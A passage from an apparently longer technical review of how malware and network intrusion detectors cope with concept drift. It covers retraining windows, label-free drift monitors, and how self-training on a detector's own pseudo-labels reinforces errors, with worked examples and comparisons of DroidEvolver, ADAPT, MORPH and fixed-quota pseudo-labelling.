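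A short window can still work well if it contains enough samples, as Chen and colleagues' three-month window did. In Dasari's experiment on loan defaults, by contrast, the accuracy of a model that learned from every sample fell from 0.715 to 0.702 when scheduled retrains replaced it with one trained on a small recent set, because each replacement discarded what the model had learned earlier. The right window length depends on the features and the number of labels, so an operator should compare several windows on past data in time order. An operator can also remove harmful old samples from storage, but this has its own risks.

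### Can an operator act before accuracy falls?

All the policies so far respond to drift or follow a fixed schedule, but some researchers try to prepare the detector in advance. *HYDRA* (2026) describes an Android detector that learns representations intended to stay valid as malware changes, rather than waiting for drift and then labelling samples. Michel and colleagues similarly select stable features for network traffic.

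Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, use the word "proactive" for something different. Their system, DriftXpert, monitors network traffic without labels and updates an intrusion detector when the traffic changes. It takes the internal representation that the detector computes for each flow and groups the representations of older flows into clusters. A flow counts as an outlier if its distance from its cluster centre exceeds the average distance by a chosen number of standard deviations. The monitor then computes

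outlier ratio = share of outliers in recent traffic / share of outliers in older traffic.

A ratio above a threshold triggers an update. Zha and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as evidence of drift and let the operator choose the threshold. A threshold of 1 would be impractical, because random variation alone would push the ratio above it in roughly half of the periods without drift.

In one test on CICIDS-2017, a public set of simulated network attacks, 15% of the older flows and 61% of the drifted flows were outliers, so the ratio across all clusters was about 4. The monitor also detected the drift in the three other tests on public data. But all four tests contained drift, so they provide no estimate of its false alarm rate.

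These tests also cannot show the benefit of updating the detector before accuracy falls. Zha and colleagues split the public data by flow distribution rather than by time, which gave them an old set and a drifted set with no period in between when an early update could have prevented errors. The monitor goes off only after drifted flows have entered the traffic, and the update then trains on labelled examples of them. The monitor can warn earlier than an error-based one, which needs labels to detect drift, but the update still can't start until labels are available.

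Zha and colleagues also collected several months of traffic from a large company in early 2026 and split it by month. This setting is more realistic, but the updated model again learned from the later traffic after the change. To show that early action helps, an experiment would have to replay such traffic in time order with realistic label delays, and record when the alarm was raised and when accuracy first fell. It would also have to count the attacks missed under DriftXpert and under a fixed schedule with the same number of updates.

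## How does a detector that learns from its own predictions reinforce its errors?

An operator who doesn't want to wait for labels can update the detector immediately by self-training, which means training it on its own predictions. The current detector h classifies a batch S of unlabelled samples, and the operator fits a new detector h′ to the results. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) defines the step as

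h′ = the model f with the smallest Σ ℓ(f(x), h(x)), summed over the samples x in S,

where the loss ℓ is larger the more f disagrees with h. No true label appears in this formula. If h misclassified a sample, the new detector has a lower loss when it repeats the error than when it corrects it.

### How an error becomes training data

Self-poisoning develops in a loop:

1. Drift makes the detector less reliable, so more of its predictions are wrong.
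2. Some of the wrong predictions have high confidence.
3. The operator adds them to the training data as if they were true labels.
4. Training moves the boundary between the classes to fit them.
5. The new detector misclassifies more samples of the same kind, and these become the next round's training data.

A decision tree that retrains on its own predictions can become more confident in its errors. The tree sorts apps into groups with similar features and scores each group by the share of its training apps labeled malicious. Suppose one group contains 80 benign and 20 malicious training apps. The tree then classifies every new app in the group as benign, with 80% confidence. Malware authors now release a family whose features place it in this group, and 90 of the next 100 apps there are malicious. The tree labels all 100 benign. After retraining on the old and new apps together, the group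 has 180 benign labels and 20 malicious ones, and the confidence rises to 90%. Another 100 apps mislabeled in the same way raise it to 93%.

With true labels, the group would have contained 90 benign and 110 malicious apps after the first month, and the tree would have started to flag apps in that group. Instead, the pseudo-labels made the tree more confident that the apps were harmless, without any new evidence. In a linear model or a neural network, the error can also spread to other apps, because an update that lowers one app's score also lowers the scores of apps that share its features.

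### Why filtering by confidence is not enough

The usual precaution is to keep a pseudo-label only if the detector's confidence in it exceeds a cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 75% would not have helped, because the tree was 80% confident from the start. A cutoff of 85% would have kept the new apps out, but not if the group had started with 95 benign apps and 5 malicious ones.

A filter of this kind works well only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that its predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In *MORPH*, a study of self-training for neural networks, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) plotted the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions on Windows and Android software. Correct predictions generally had higher confidence, but some incorrect ones also had high confidence. Drift makes this worse, because the detector derives its confidence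 from the old relationship between features and labels. It can label a new malicious app benign with high confidence if the app closely resembles old benign ones.

The rarity of malware can hide the problem. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 new apps are malicious, and that the detector catches 700 of these, misses 300 and flags 90 benign apps. A filter then keeps 90% of the correct benign predictions, half of the correct malicious ones, 40% of the misses and 10% of the false alarms:

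| True class | Pseudo-label | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | 8,910 | 8,019 |
| Benign | Malicious | 90 | 9 |
| Malicious | Malicious | 700 | 350 |
| Malicious | Benign | 300 | 120 |

After filtering, 98.5% of the pseudo-labels are correct, but 120 of the 470 remaining malicious apps, or 26%, are labeled benign, only slightly less than the 30% before filtering. The share of apps labeled malicious has also dropped to 4.2%, although 10% of the apps are malicious. A detector trained on these data will tend to treat malware as rarer than it is and to give new malware lower scores.

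The numbers are invented, but research supports the pattern. On Android data, detectors are less confident about malware than about benign apps, as described in the first section, so a single cutoff removes a larger share of correct malicious labels than of correct benign ones. Alam and colleagues add in the MORPH paper that drift in malware mostly causes misses, while false alarms stay fairly rare. A low-confidence prediction is therefore often right if it is malicious but more likely to be wrong if it is benign. This is also why most errors that enter the training data are malware labeled benign. Some later methods use separate cutoffs for the two classes.

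### When analysts check only the alarms

A similar loop can arise even when analysts provide true labels. Analysts usually investigate alarms, because those samples might need a response. If all other samples enter the training data as benign, the detector's predictions still determine which of its errors analysts can correct.

Suppose a network carries 100,000 flows, of which 200 are attacks. The detector catches 150 attacks and also flags 1,000 benign flows. Analysts check all 1,150 alarms and change 1,000 labels from malicious to benign. Nobody checks the other 98,850 flows, so the 50 missed attacks keep their benign labels. When the detector trains on these labels, both the corrections and the uncorrected errors push it to flag fewer flows.

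The operator's statistics may look better as a result. If the retrained detector catches 130 attacks and flags 600 benign flows in the next batch of the same size, precision rises from 13% to 18%. Analysts have fewer false alarms, but the detector now misses 70 attacks instead of 50. Recall has fallen, but the operator can't compute it without knowing how many attacks the detector missed.

Leaving unchecked flows out of the training data would avoid the false benign labels. But the new detector would learn only from flows that the old one flagged, so it would have no examples of the attacks that the old one missed. Random checks of unflagged flows find such attacks slowly. In the example, it would take 2,000 checks on average to find one. Incident investigations, user reports and later antivirus scans reveal other missed attacks.

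### A simple model of the miss rate

A short recursion shows how reinforcement, correction and drift interact. Let m be the miss rate (the false negative rate) before an update. Then

m(next) = (1 + g)(1 − v)m + d,

where v is the share of misses that true labels correct before the update, g is the extra share of misses that training on the uncorrected ones causes, and d is the increase from new drift. This is a teaching model, and its values below are not estimates for any real detector.

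With m = 5%, g = 0.3, d = 1% and no corrections (v = 0), the miss rate rises to 7.5%, 10.75% and 14.98% in three rounds. Drift alone (g = 0) would have raised it to only 8%, so almost 7 percentage points come from reinforcement. The table shows the effect of correcting some of the misses:

| Share of misses corrected (v) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 10.75% | 14.98% | Keeps growing |
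| 0.2 | 6.2% | 7.4% | 8.7% | Keeps growing |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| 0.4 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The outcome depends on r = (1 + g)(1 − v). If r is below 1, the miss rate settles at d/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, it grows until the mathematical model no longer applies, since a miss rate can't exceed 100%. So the miss rate stabilizes only if v is greater than g/(1 + g), which is 23% in the example. If v is only slightly higher than that, the miss rate settles at a level too high for the detector to be useful, such as 40% when v is 25%. The random check in the network example covered about 1% of the unflagged flows, so on average it would correct about 1% of the misses, far too few to stop the miss rate from growing.

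The model leaves out a lot. It treats g as constant, although a detector that is wrong more often probably also reinforces more errors. In the model, each true label corrects one miss, but a single labelled sample may help the detector recognize a whole family. Most importantly, g can be negative. If most pseudo-labels are right, they can move the boundary in the same direction as the drift and reduce the miss rate. With g = −0.2 and no true labels, the miss rate in the example would stay at 5%.

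### DroidEvolver

*DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to run a malware detector without new true labels. The Android detector used true labels only for its initial training, then updated itself with pseudo-labels as it classified new apps.

Its five linear models all use the same features: ones and zeros that record which Android functions an app calls. The models differ in their learning algorithms. Two of these, Passive Aggressive and Online Gradient Descent, have simple update rules. Adaptive Regularization of Weight Vectors also tracks how certain each weight is, while Regularized Dual Averaging and Adaptive Forward-Backward Splitting favour models with few non-zero weights. The idea is that models with different update rules should not all become outdated at the same time, so the ones that still work can teach the others. Notes from a Texas A&M University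 course, *DroidEvolver Self Evolving Android Malware Detection System (Seminar 4.2)* (2024), describe how it handles each new app:

1. Each model classifies the app and compares it with recent apps that the same model put in the same class. These come from a buffer of 500 apps, which the system keeps current by replacing one app at a time.
2. The result of the comparison is a similarity measure called the juvenilization indicator. Two thresholds on this measure determine whether the model counts as ageing for this app.
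3. If some of the models are ageing but others are not, the app counts as drifting. The models that are not ageing take a weighted vote, and the result is both the verdict and the pseudo-label.
4. The system adds any new function calls in the app to its feature list and trains only the ageing models on the pseudo-label.
5. If no model is ageing, or if all of them are, all five vote and none of them learns from the app.

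The ageing test compares the app with others that the model itself classified, so it doesn't check whether the model is right. If the model has already classified similar malware as benign, new malware of that kind will look familiar. The test can also flag a model as ageing when that model is right and the others are wrong.

The Passive Aggressive algorithm shows what happens then. In its basic form, it updates the weights w with

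w(new) = w + y · max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖² · x,

where the label y is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. Suppose that a malicious app has four of the listed features, so ‖x‖² = 4, and that the model correctly gives it a score w·x of 0.6. The other models vote benign, so y = −1. The update lowers each of the four weights by 1.6/4 = 0.4, which changes the app's score from 0.6 to −1. Another malicious app that shares three of these features loses 1.2 points, although the system has never seen it. One wrong vote has made a correct model wrong about this app and perhaps about its relatives.

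Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. If five models were each wrong on 20% of the apps, independently of one another, a majority vote would be wrong on 5.8%, compared with 20% if they were all wrong on the same apps. DroidEvolver's models share their initial training data, their features and their linear form, so they probably make many of the same errors.

The original results were nevertheless impressive. Xu and colleagues used 33,294 benign and 34,722 malicious apps from 2011 to 2016. They trained the detector on 6,286 apps from 2011 and had it classify 57,539 apps from the following five years. Its F1 started at 95.27% and fell by an average of 1.06% per year. In the fifth year, its F1 was about ten times that of MaMaDroid, which did not update itself. *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform* (Xu, 2018) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which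 accuracy started at 95.28% and fell by an average of 1.68% per year.

Two features of the data made the task easier than it would be in deployment. The data left out ambiguous apps, because an app counted as benign only if none of 63 antivirus scanners flagged it and as malicious only if at least 15 did. About half of the apps were malicious, whereas the *TESSERACT* rules assume 10% for Android.

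The share of malware in the data affects both the score and the pseudo-labels. On apps from 2012, the *DroidEvolver Self Evolving Android Malware Detection System (Seminar 4.2)* notes list 382 misses among 5,777 malicious apps and 98 false alarms among 5,789 benign ones, for an F1 of 95.69%. With the same error rates but only 10% malware, F1 would be about 89.5%, and the share of malicious predictions that are wrong would rise from 1.8% to 14%. The share of benign predictions that are wrong would fall from 6.3% to 0.7%, but the detector would still miss the same fraction of malware and would have far fewer correct examples of new malware to learn from.

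Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, retested DroidEvolver after removing such biases, including the unrealistic share of malware. According to Alam and colleagues in *ADAPT*, DroidEvolver performed much worse than in the original study, and its performance dropped suddenly and severely because of self-poisoning. Kan and colleagues' improved version, DroidEvolver++, also deteriorated rapidly after a short time when it had only pseudo-labels to learn from.

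The voting rule may explain why the collapse was sudden, even though the recursion above predicts steady growth. As long as most models are right about a type of app, their votes can correct the rest. Once most are wrong, their votes train the remaining correct models to make the same error.

Two later experiments help separate the effect of pseudo-labels from other weaknesses. For *MORPH*, Alam and colleagues trained DroidEvolver++ on Android apps from 2019 and tested it on apps from the next two years. Its average F1 was only 23.3%. But its five linear models also did badly without updates, and the pseudo-label updates lowered F1 by only another 2.65%. Most of the failure in that test therefore came from the linear models' inability to cope with the drift, and self-poisoning added a little.

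The experiment by Chen and colleagues from the first section isolates the effect of the labels better because it compares pseudo-labels with true labels on the same apps. DroidEvolver's F1 was clearly lower with pseudo-labels. But in the original study, true labels for at least 60% of the drifting apps kept the average F1 above 92%, only slightly better than the 87% to 92% reached with pseudo-labels. How much pseudo-labels lower F1 thus depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong to begin with, and DroidEvolver had few errors to reinforce on easy, balanced data.

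### When can self-training keep up with drift?

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out conditions under which self-training can follow a changing stream. A classifier starts with labelled data and then receives a series of unlabelled batches, each slightly different from the last. In gradual self-training, the classifier labels the first batch, a new classifier trains on those pseudo-labels and labels the second batch, and so on. This should work if each change between batches is small enough for most of the pseudo-labels to be right.

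Their main result concerns linear classifiers whose weights have a length of at most R. It measures errors with the ramp loss L, which is 1 for a misclassified sample, 0 for one that is correct by a sufficient margin, and in between for a correct sample close to the boundary. The result needs four assumptions:

- *The classes stay separable.* For every batch, some linear classifier has a loss of at most α*, although it need not be the same classifier each time.
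- *Every sample moves only a little.* Within each class, it must be possible to turn one batch's distribution into the next without moving any point by more than ρ, where ρ is less than the margin 1/R. The smallest ρ that allows this is called the Wasserstein-infinity distance.
- *The class shares stay the same.* Malware can't become more or less common.
- *The feature values are bounded on average.* The mean squared length of the feature vectors is at most B².

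If a classifier θ has loss L(θ, P) on the old distribution P, and θ′ is the result of self-training on n unlabelled samples from the new distribution Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(θ′, Q) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L(θ, P) + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n.

The first term is the old error multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the shift. The second is the error that even a good linear classifier would make, and the third is the uncertainty from a finite sample. The proof relies on the margin. If a sample was on the correct side of the decision boundary by more than ρ and then moves by at most ρ, it stays on the correct side, so its pseudo-label is right. If most pseudo-labels are right and a good classifier exists, training on them produces a fairly good classifier.

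Like the recursion for the miss rate, the bound multiplies the old error by a factor and adds a term for new error. The factor is always at least 2, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose α* is zero, the number of samples is unlimited, the initial loss is 1%, and each shift is half the margin, which makes the factor 4. The loss is then at most 4% after one step, 16% after two and 64% after three. After four steps, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the loss. Even with tiny shifts, it exceeds 100% after seven steps.

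This exponential growth is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues show that it can occur. For any initial loss α₀ of up to 25%, they construct a series of 2T batches that meets all the assumptions and after which the loss is at least the smaller of 0.5 and ½ · 2^T · α₀. With an initial loss of 1%, the loss is at least 32% after 12 batches. Even without drift, a single round of self-training can double the loss, while leaving the classifier alone would not have changed it.

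Gradual self-training can also avoid reinforcing errors. It never makes any if the classes are perfectly separable, the samples are unlimited and the first classifier makes no errors. In an idealized case where each class forms a round Gaussian cloud that moves slowly, it finds the best classifier for each new batch, even if the first classifier was slightly off.

To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues used synthetic data, images of handwritten digits that they gradually rotated by up to 60 degrees, and American high school portraits from 1905 to 1973, which the model had to classify by gender. The table shows accuracy on the last batch:

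| Method | Synthetic | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the last batch only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On the rotated digits, going through the batches in sequence worked far better than pooling them. Each step left out the 10% of images with the model's least confident predictions, but the findings were similar without this filter.

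Regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, was also essential. Without it, retraining need not change a classifier, because the classifier already agrees with all of its own labels. In a separate test on rotated digits, more unlabelled data did not make up for the lack of regularization. Accuracy without it was about 55% with either 2,000 or 20,000 images, compared with 93% and 87%, respectively, with it.

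In the experiment most relevant to security, Kumar and colleagues mixed a growing share of strongly rotated images into the unrotated ones, instead of rotating all the digits a little at each step. In the first of 20 steps, 5% of the images were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, in the second 10%, and so on. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as training on the last batch directly (33.0%). Each batch as a whole was similar to the previous one, but the rotated images were all far from the unrotated ones, so the model had no intermediate examples to learn from.

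New attacks often arrive this way. Suppose a new malware family makes up 1% of malware in its first month and looks nothing like earlier families. The overall distribution has barely changed, but the Wasserstein-infinity distance is the full distance between the new family and the old ones, because it measures the farthest that any sample must move. If this distance exceeds the margin, the guarantee no longer applies, and the detector may label the whole family benign. A sudden wave of attacks also breaks the assumption of constant class shares. If attackers copy the features of benign software closely enough, no linear classifier can separate the classes, so the first assumption fails too.

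In *ADAPT*, Alam and colleagues argue that malware data usually change gradually enough for self-training. On two Android datasets, they found that the distance between the training data and each later month grew progressively. But their measure of feature change, which they approximated with Gaussian distributions, reflects how far the distribution moves as a whole. A small new malware family hardly affects it, even if that family is far from everything the detector was trained on. The measurements are therefore compatible with gradual drift in most apps and abrupt drift in the ones that matter most.

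Whether a detector can learn to recognize new malware families from its own predictions may depend on how much data it has. In the MORPH experiments, Alam and colleagues found that drift did less damage on Windows files than on Android apps, which they attribute mainly to the Windows dataset having about 100 times as much new malware per month. With so many variants of each new family, some are likely to resemble known malware. The detector labels those correctly, and training on them can help it recognize the rest. In the Android data, only 45 of 122 training families had five or more samples, so the detector would probably miss every member of a new family.

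Outside security, Mishra (2026) notes in *RDumb++* that label-free methods for adapting image classifiers also struggle when the data change quickly or the stream is very long. Li and Bertino (2025) describe fully label-free adaptation for malware as largely unexplored in *LFreeDA*. Alam and colleagues conclude in *MORPH* that self-training may not work at all on a malware family that differs greatly from all earlier ones, because the detector can learn from the new family only if at least some of its members receive correct pseudo-labels. An analyst then has to label the first examples.

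## Does retraining on pseudo-labels help?

Two recent studies gave opposite answers. Alam and colleagues designed ADAPT, a method that retrains a malware detector every month with the help of its own predictions. It raised F1 by up to 20 points over a detector that never changed. Minnei and colleagues tried simpler kinds of pseudo-labelling and found that they usually made detectors worse than no retraining at all. Both studies used the EMBER collection of Windows files, so a difference in data can't be the whole explanation. (F1 scores in this section are percentages.)

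### How ADAPT works

ADAPT starts with a set of samples that have true labels and a model trained on them. Each month it repeats four steps:

1. The current model classifies the month's unlabelled samples. ADAPT keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and it adds these samples to the original labelled data.
2. It makes slightly altered copies of the samples (data augmentation).
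3. It blends pairs of samples into new ones (mixup).
4. It retrains the model on the merged data, the copies and the blends.

ADAPT uses each month's pseudo-labels for only one update. The next month, it goes back to the original labelled data and adds only the new month's pseudo-labels. Wrong labels therefore don't accumulate in the training data, but a mistake can still persist because the model that learned from it labels the next month's samples.

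*Thresholds.* Malware and benign samples have separate thresholds, because detectors tend to be less confident about malware. Let μ be the model's mean confidence in the samples that it assigned to a class this month, τ the base threshold for that class, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. The threshold for the month is

τ(new) = λμ + (1 − λ)τ.

Suppose that τ is 0.9 for both classes and λ is 0.5. If the mean confidence is 0.75 for malware and 0.97 for benign samples, the malware threshold falls to 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.825, and the benign threshold rises to 0.935. An app that the model classifies as malicious with 85% confidence then enters the training data, but one that it classifies as benign with 92% confidence does not. A common threshold of 0.9 would exclude the first app and include the second.

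To augment the training data, ADAPT copies a sample and replaces a small, randomly chosen share of its features with values from other samples of the same class. If 40% of malicious apps can read text messages, replacing that feature gives a malicious app's copy a 40% chance of having the permission. The copy may have a combination of features that no real app could have. ADAPT then classifies the copy with the current model and discards it if the prediction differs from the label.

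This check removes copies that have crossed the boundary between the classes, but it can't detect a wrong pseudo-label. If the model has labelled a malicious app benign, ADAPT keeps the copies that the model also classifies as benign and throws out any that it correctly classifies as malicious.

*Mixup.* ADAPT blends two samples with a random weight w:

x(new) = w · x₁ + (1 − w) · x₂ and y(new) = w · y₁ + (1 − w) · y₂.

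With w = 0.7, mixing a malicious app (y = 1) with a benign one (y = 0) produces a sample with the label 0.7. Training on such labels makes the model less certain about samples that lie between the classes, so its confidence should better indicate which pseudo-labels are right. Random forests can't use fractional labels, so for them ADAPT uses the label of the sample with the larger weight. In a test with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the plain model was clearly overconfident. Augmentation reduced the overconfidence, and adding mixup reduced it further.

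Alam and colleagues also removed one component at a time, using six months of Android apps. The neural network's F1 was 85.2 with the full method, 84.8 without augmentation, 81.5 without mixup and 81.2 when both classes used the high benign threshold. XGBoost's F1 never fell by more than 1.1 points. A lower malware threshold therefore helped the neural network, but this test doesn't separate that benefit from the effect of adjusting the thresholds every month.

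### Does a lower malware threshold let in errors?

Lowering the threshold for malware pseudo-labels from 0.9 to 0.825 can add wrong labels to the training data. Suppose 100 apps have malware scores between these thresholds, with an average of 0.86. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 14 of them are benign, and the lower threshold adds all 14 to the training data as malware. If the model is overconfident, more than 14 benign apps are mislabeled.

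The thresholds that worked best in tuning were even further apart than in the example. The base threshold was between 0.63 and 0.70 for malware, depending on the model, and between 0.96 and 0.98 for benign samples. On one of the Android datasets, errors were much more common among malicious pseudo-labels than benign ones, and they increased further after about four years.

Alam and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off. Developers of benign apps have no reason to evade a detector, and an uncertain malware prediction may be one of the few available examples of malware that has changed.

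On that dataset, ADAPT cut the share of malware that XGBoost missed from 42.7% to 22.2% but raised its false positive rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. With 13,895 malicious and 175,048 benign apps in the test data, that is roughly 2,850 more detections and 2,260 more false alarms. The neural network improved on both measures, apparently because wrong labels affected it less. Its share of missed malware fell from 49.9% to 29.4%, and its false positive rate fell from 1.67% to 0.81%.

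Another risk is that ADAPT lowers the threshold when the mean confidence μ falls, whatever the cause. When malware drifts, μ falls and the lower threshold admits useful examples. But μ also falls when the model narrowly misclassifies many benign apps as malware, because those apps are included in the mean.

The mathematical analysis of ADAPT doesn't remove this concern. It extends Kumar, Ma and Liang's bound from the previous section to cases where malware can shift further than benign software. However, the final bound covers only samples that pass the thresholds, which excludes drifted malware that falls below them.

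### How much did ADAPT improve detection?

Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT on five datasets. Two consist of Android apps, one with Drebin features from 2019 to 2021 and one with APIGraph features from 2012 to 2018. APIGraph groups functions with similar meanings, which makes the features more stable. Two other datasets, BODMAS and the 2018 part of EMBER, contain Windows programs, and the last contains PDF files from ten weeks in 2012. Each cell in the table gives the F1 of a model that never changed, a model with ADAPT, and a model retrained with true labels:

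| Dataset | XGBoost | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 44.9 / 57.1 / 68.3 | 40.9 / 50.5 / 74.6 | 33.2 / 49.8 / 53.4 |
| APIGraph | 66.5 / 73.2 / 85.5 | 57.0 / 76.8 / 89.0 | 46.8 / 67.2 / 78.9 |
| BODMAS | 99.2 / 99.6 / 99.6 | 98.2 / 98.6 / 98.8 | 96.3 / 96.1 / 96.6 |
| EMBER | 92.3 / 93.5 / 93.1 | 88.1 / 89.1 / 90.0 | 86.3 / 86.2 / 87.1 |
| PDF | 97.9 / 98.6 / 99.2 | 97.4 / 97.2 / 97.6 | 98.0 / 99.1 / 98.8 |

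ADAPT raised F1 in 12 of the 15 cases and lowered it by 0.1 or 0.2 points in the other three. The large gains were all on Android apps, where the unchanged models had lost the most. With XGBoost on Drebin, ADAPT closed about half of the gap to the model with true labels and reduced the false positive rate from 0.66% to 0.24%. But the detector still missed 56.6% of the malware, compared with 65.6% without updates and 41.2% with true labels. The test data contain only 822 malicious apps, so ADAPT caught about 74 more of them in 18 months.

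Other self-training methods were less reliable. DroidEvolver++ scored lower than every unchanged model on EMBER and the PDF files. An adaptive random forest, which updates its trees after each sample, reached an F1 of 69.7 on EMBER but flagged 91.8% of the benign files as malicious. Slightly more than half of the files in that test are malicious, so flagging every file would have given an F1 of about 69.

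Three features of the experiment make it hard to say how much of ADAPT's gain came from pseudo-labels:

- The unchanged models and the models with true labels used neither augmentation nor mixup. This probably explains how ADAPT could beat true labels in two cases. A model trained once with augmentation and mixup would have shown how much these techniques achieve without pseudo-labels.
- For the Android datasets, Alam and colleagues used six months of labelled apps after the training period to choose ADAPT's settings, trying 200 combinations. For Drebin, this meant 11,326 true labels. An operator who had them could also train on them, and the unchanged model in the comparison did not.
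- The scores with true labels are not an upper limit. When analysts labelled the 50 most uncertain apps each month, XGBoost reached 81.3 on Drebin, well above the 68.3 in the table. A possible reason is that the analysts' labels accumulated, while the model in the table may have used only the latest month's labels in addition to the original data.

Those 50 true labels a month helped XGBoost more than pseudo-labels did, though they cover only about 4% of the apps in the Drebin test and 2% of those in the APIGraph test. Even with the 50 apps chosen at random, XGBoost reached an F1 of 62.5 on Drebin and 79.2 on APIGraph, compared with 57.1 and 73.2 using ADAPT and no new true labels. When the 50 most uncertain apps were labeled instead, adding ADAPT raised F1 only from 81.3 to 81.7 on Drebin and from 88.7 to 89.4 on APIGraph. On APIGraph, it reduced missed malware from 15.8% to 9.6% but more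 than doubled false alarms, from 0.36% to 0.79%.

ADAPT also takes longer to train, because augmentation and mixup roughly triple the amount of data. Training time usually increased three- to fivefold, but for XGBoost on Drebin it rose from 90 seconds to 1,379. Classifying a new app takes no longer.

### When pseudo-labels made detectors worse

Minnei and colleagues compared analyst labels, pseudo-labels and combinations of both on the two streams from the first section. One contained 1.5 million EMBER files from 2017 and 2018, with monthly updates after a first month of fully labelled data. The other came from ELSA, a collection of Android apps, 10% of them malware, and had quarterly updates.

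The pseudo-labelling experiments used a quota of 10%, 20%, 60% or 80% of each batch and adjusted the confidence thresholds to fill it. One version used the same threshold for both classes, while the other used separate thresholds and reserved 80% of the quota for malware so that benign samples would not dominate. All pseudo-labels stayed in the training data permanently.

The table shows the average F1 of a random forest, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. The ranges for pseudo-labels cover all four quotas.

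| Update policy | EMBER | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| True labels for 1%: random choice / best method | 76.7 / 78.3 | 78.0 / 80.8 |
| True labels for 2%: random choice / best method | 81.4 / 81.9 | 80.1 / 83.1 |
| True labels for 5%: random choice / best method | 83.1 / 86.5 | 80.7 / 84.0 |
| True labels for 10%: random choice / best method | 86.5 / 90.4 | 81.4 / 84.5 |
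| True labels for every sample | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Pseudo-labels only, one threshold | 55.7–60.9 | 75.0–78.0 |
| Pseudo-labels only, separate thresholds | 54.6–59.8 | 77.3–77.9 |

Detectors retrained on pseudo-labels alone never beat an unchanged detector. On EMBER, retraining lowered the score by 5 to 12 points, with the largest drops at the two largest quotas. On ELSA, the random forest's score dropped little, but a linear model's fell from 80.0 to as low as 70.7 with separate thresholds.

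Analyst labels did far better than pseudo-labels. Labelling a well-chosen 10% of the EMBER files gave a score within a point of labelling all of them. On ELSA, the linear model scored slightly higher with a well-chosen 10% of the labels than with all of them (86.3 against 85.4). The tables show that analyst labels alone achieved the 90% reduction in labelling, although the abstract attributes it to combining them with pseudo-labels.

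A poor method of choosing samples can be worse than choosing them at random. With a 1% budget on EMBER, a method that selected the most varied files scored 64.8, below both random selection and no retraining.

On EMBER, having analysts label randomly chosen files helped more than any number of pseudo-labels. Labeling 1% of the files this way, about 625 a month, raised F1 by 10 points. The 80% quota added about 50,000 pseudo-labels a month and lowered F1 by 10 points. On ELSA, 1% is only about 140 apps a quarter, and labeling so few at random did not help.

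Pseudo-labels did help as a supplement to a small number of analyst labels. Analysts label their share of each batch first, and the detector retrains on those labels before it pseudo-labels any of the rest, so it has already seen some of the new malware. The combination clearly beat analyst labels alone when the labeling budget was below about 2%. With larger budgets the benefit faded because the analysts' labels were already enough. The best results came from small pseudo-label quotas, 20% of each batch on ELSA and 10% on EMBER.

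The size of this benefit is uncertain because Minnei and colleagues reported the combination that scored highest on the test data for each dataset, which favours the combined method. An operator would have to choose the quota without knowing the test results. Even this combination did slightly worse than analyst labels alone in some months on EMBER.

### Why do the results differ?

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both trained random forests on EMBER, and pseudo-labels did not help those models in either study. It is still unclear why pseudo-labels did considerable harm in the other study when ADAPT only changed F1 from 86.3 to 86.2.

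In a third comparison, Alam and colleagues tested MORPH, the forerunner of ADAPT, with a neural network on EMBER files from the same two years that Minnei and colleagues used. Each month, MORPH picks samples at random from those it classifies as malicious with confidence above 0.6, and adds an equal number of its most confident benign predictions. Half of each training batch comes from the original labelled data. MORPH raised average F1 by 0.83 points on EMBER and by 4.07 on Android apps.

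| Design choice | ADAPT | MORPH | Fixed quotas (Minnei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original true labels | Present in full at every update | Half of each training batch | Present, but increasingly outnumbered |
| Number of pseudo-labels | All that pass the thresholds | Equal numbers for both classes | 10% to 80% of each batch |
| Choice of thresholds | Tuned on labelled data, though not on EMBER itself | Malware threshold tuned on Android apps | Set to fill the quota |
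| Measure | F1, with a variable false positive rate | F1, with a variable false positive rate | F1 at a 1% false positive rate |

Nobody has changed these choices one at a time on the same data and model, so what follows is inference.

*Keeping pseudo-labels* is probably an important cause. With a quota of 80% and batches of equal size, the single month of true labels makes up only 9% of the training data after a year. In ADAPT's tests, by contrast, one month's apps make up at most 5% of the merged data on Drebin and 14% on APIGraph, before augmentation.

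One of ADAPT's experiments supports this explanation. Alam and colleagues updated XGBoost using only pseudo-labels, without the original data. During the first 18 months on APIGraph, this was still slightly better than not updating, but over the whole test period the average F1 was 61.2, compared with 66.5 for the model that was never updated. On Drebin, the method helped throughout the first year, with a gain of 11.3 points. The original true labels therefore seem to matter more the longer self-training continues.

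A quota forces the detector to accept labels even when it is unsure. If 80% of a batch must receive pseudo-labels and 80% of those must be malicious, then 64% of all samples get a malware label. Only 10% of the ELSA apps are malware, so at least 54 of every 64 such labels would be wrong. This fits the steep drop in the linear model's F1. But it doesn't explain why F1 on EMBER still fell from 66.3 to 60.3 with the smallest quota and a single threshold, when the detector only had to accept the most confident tenth of its predictions.

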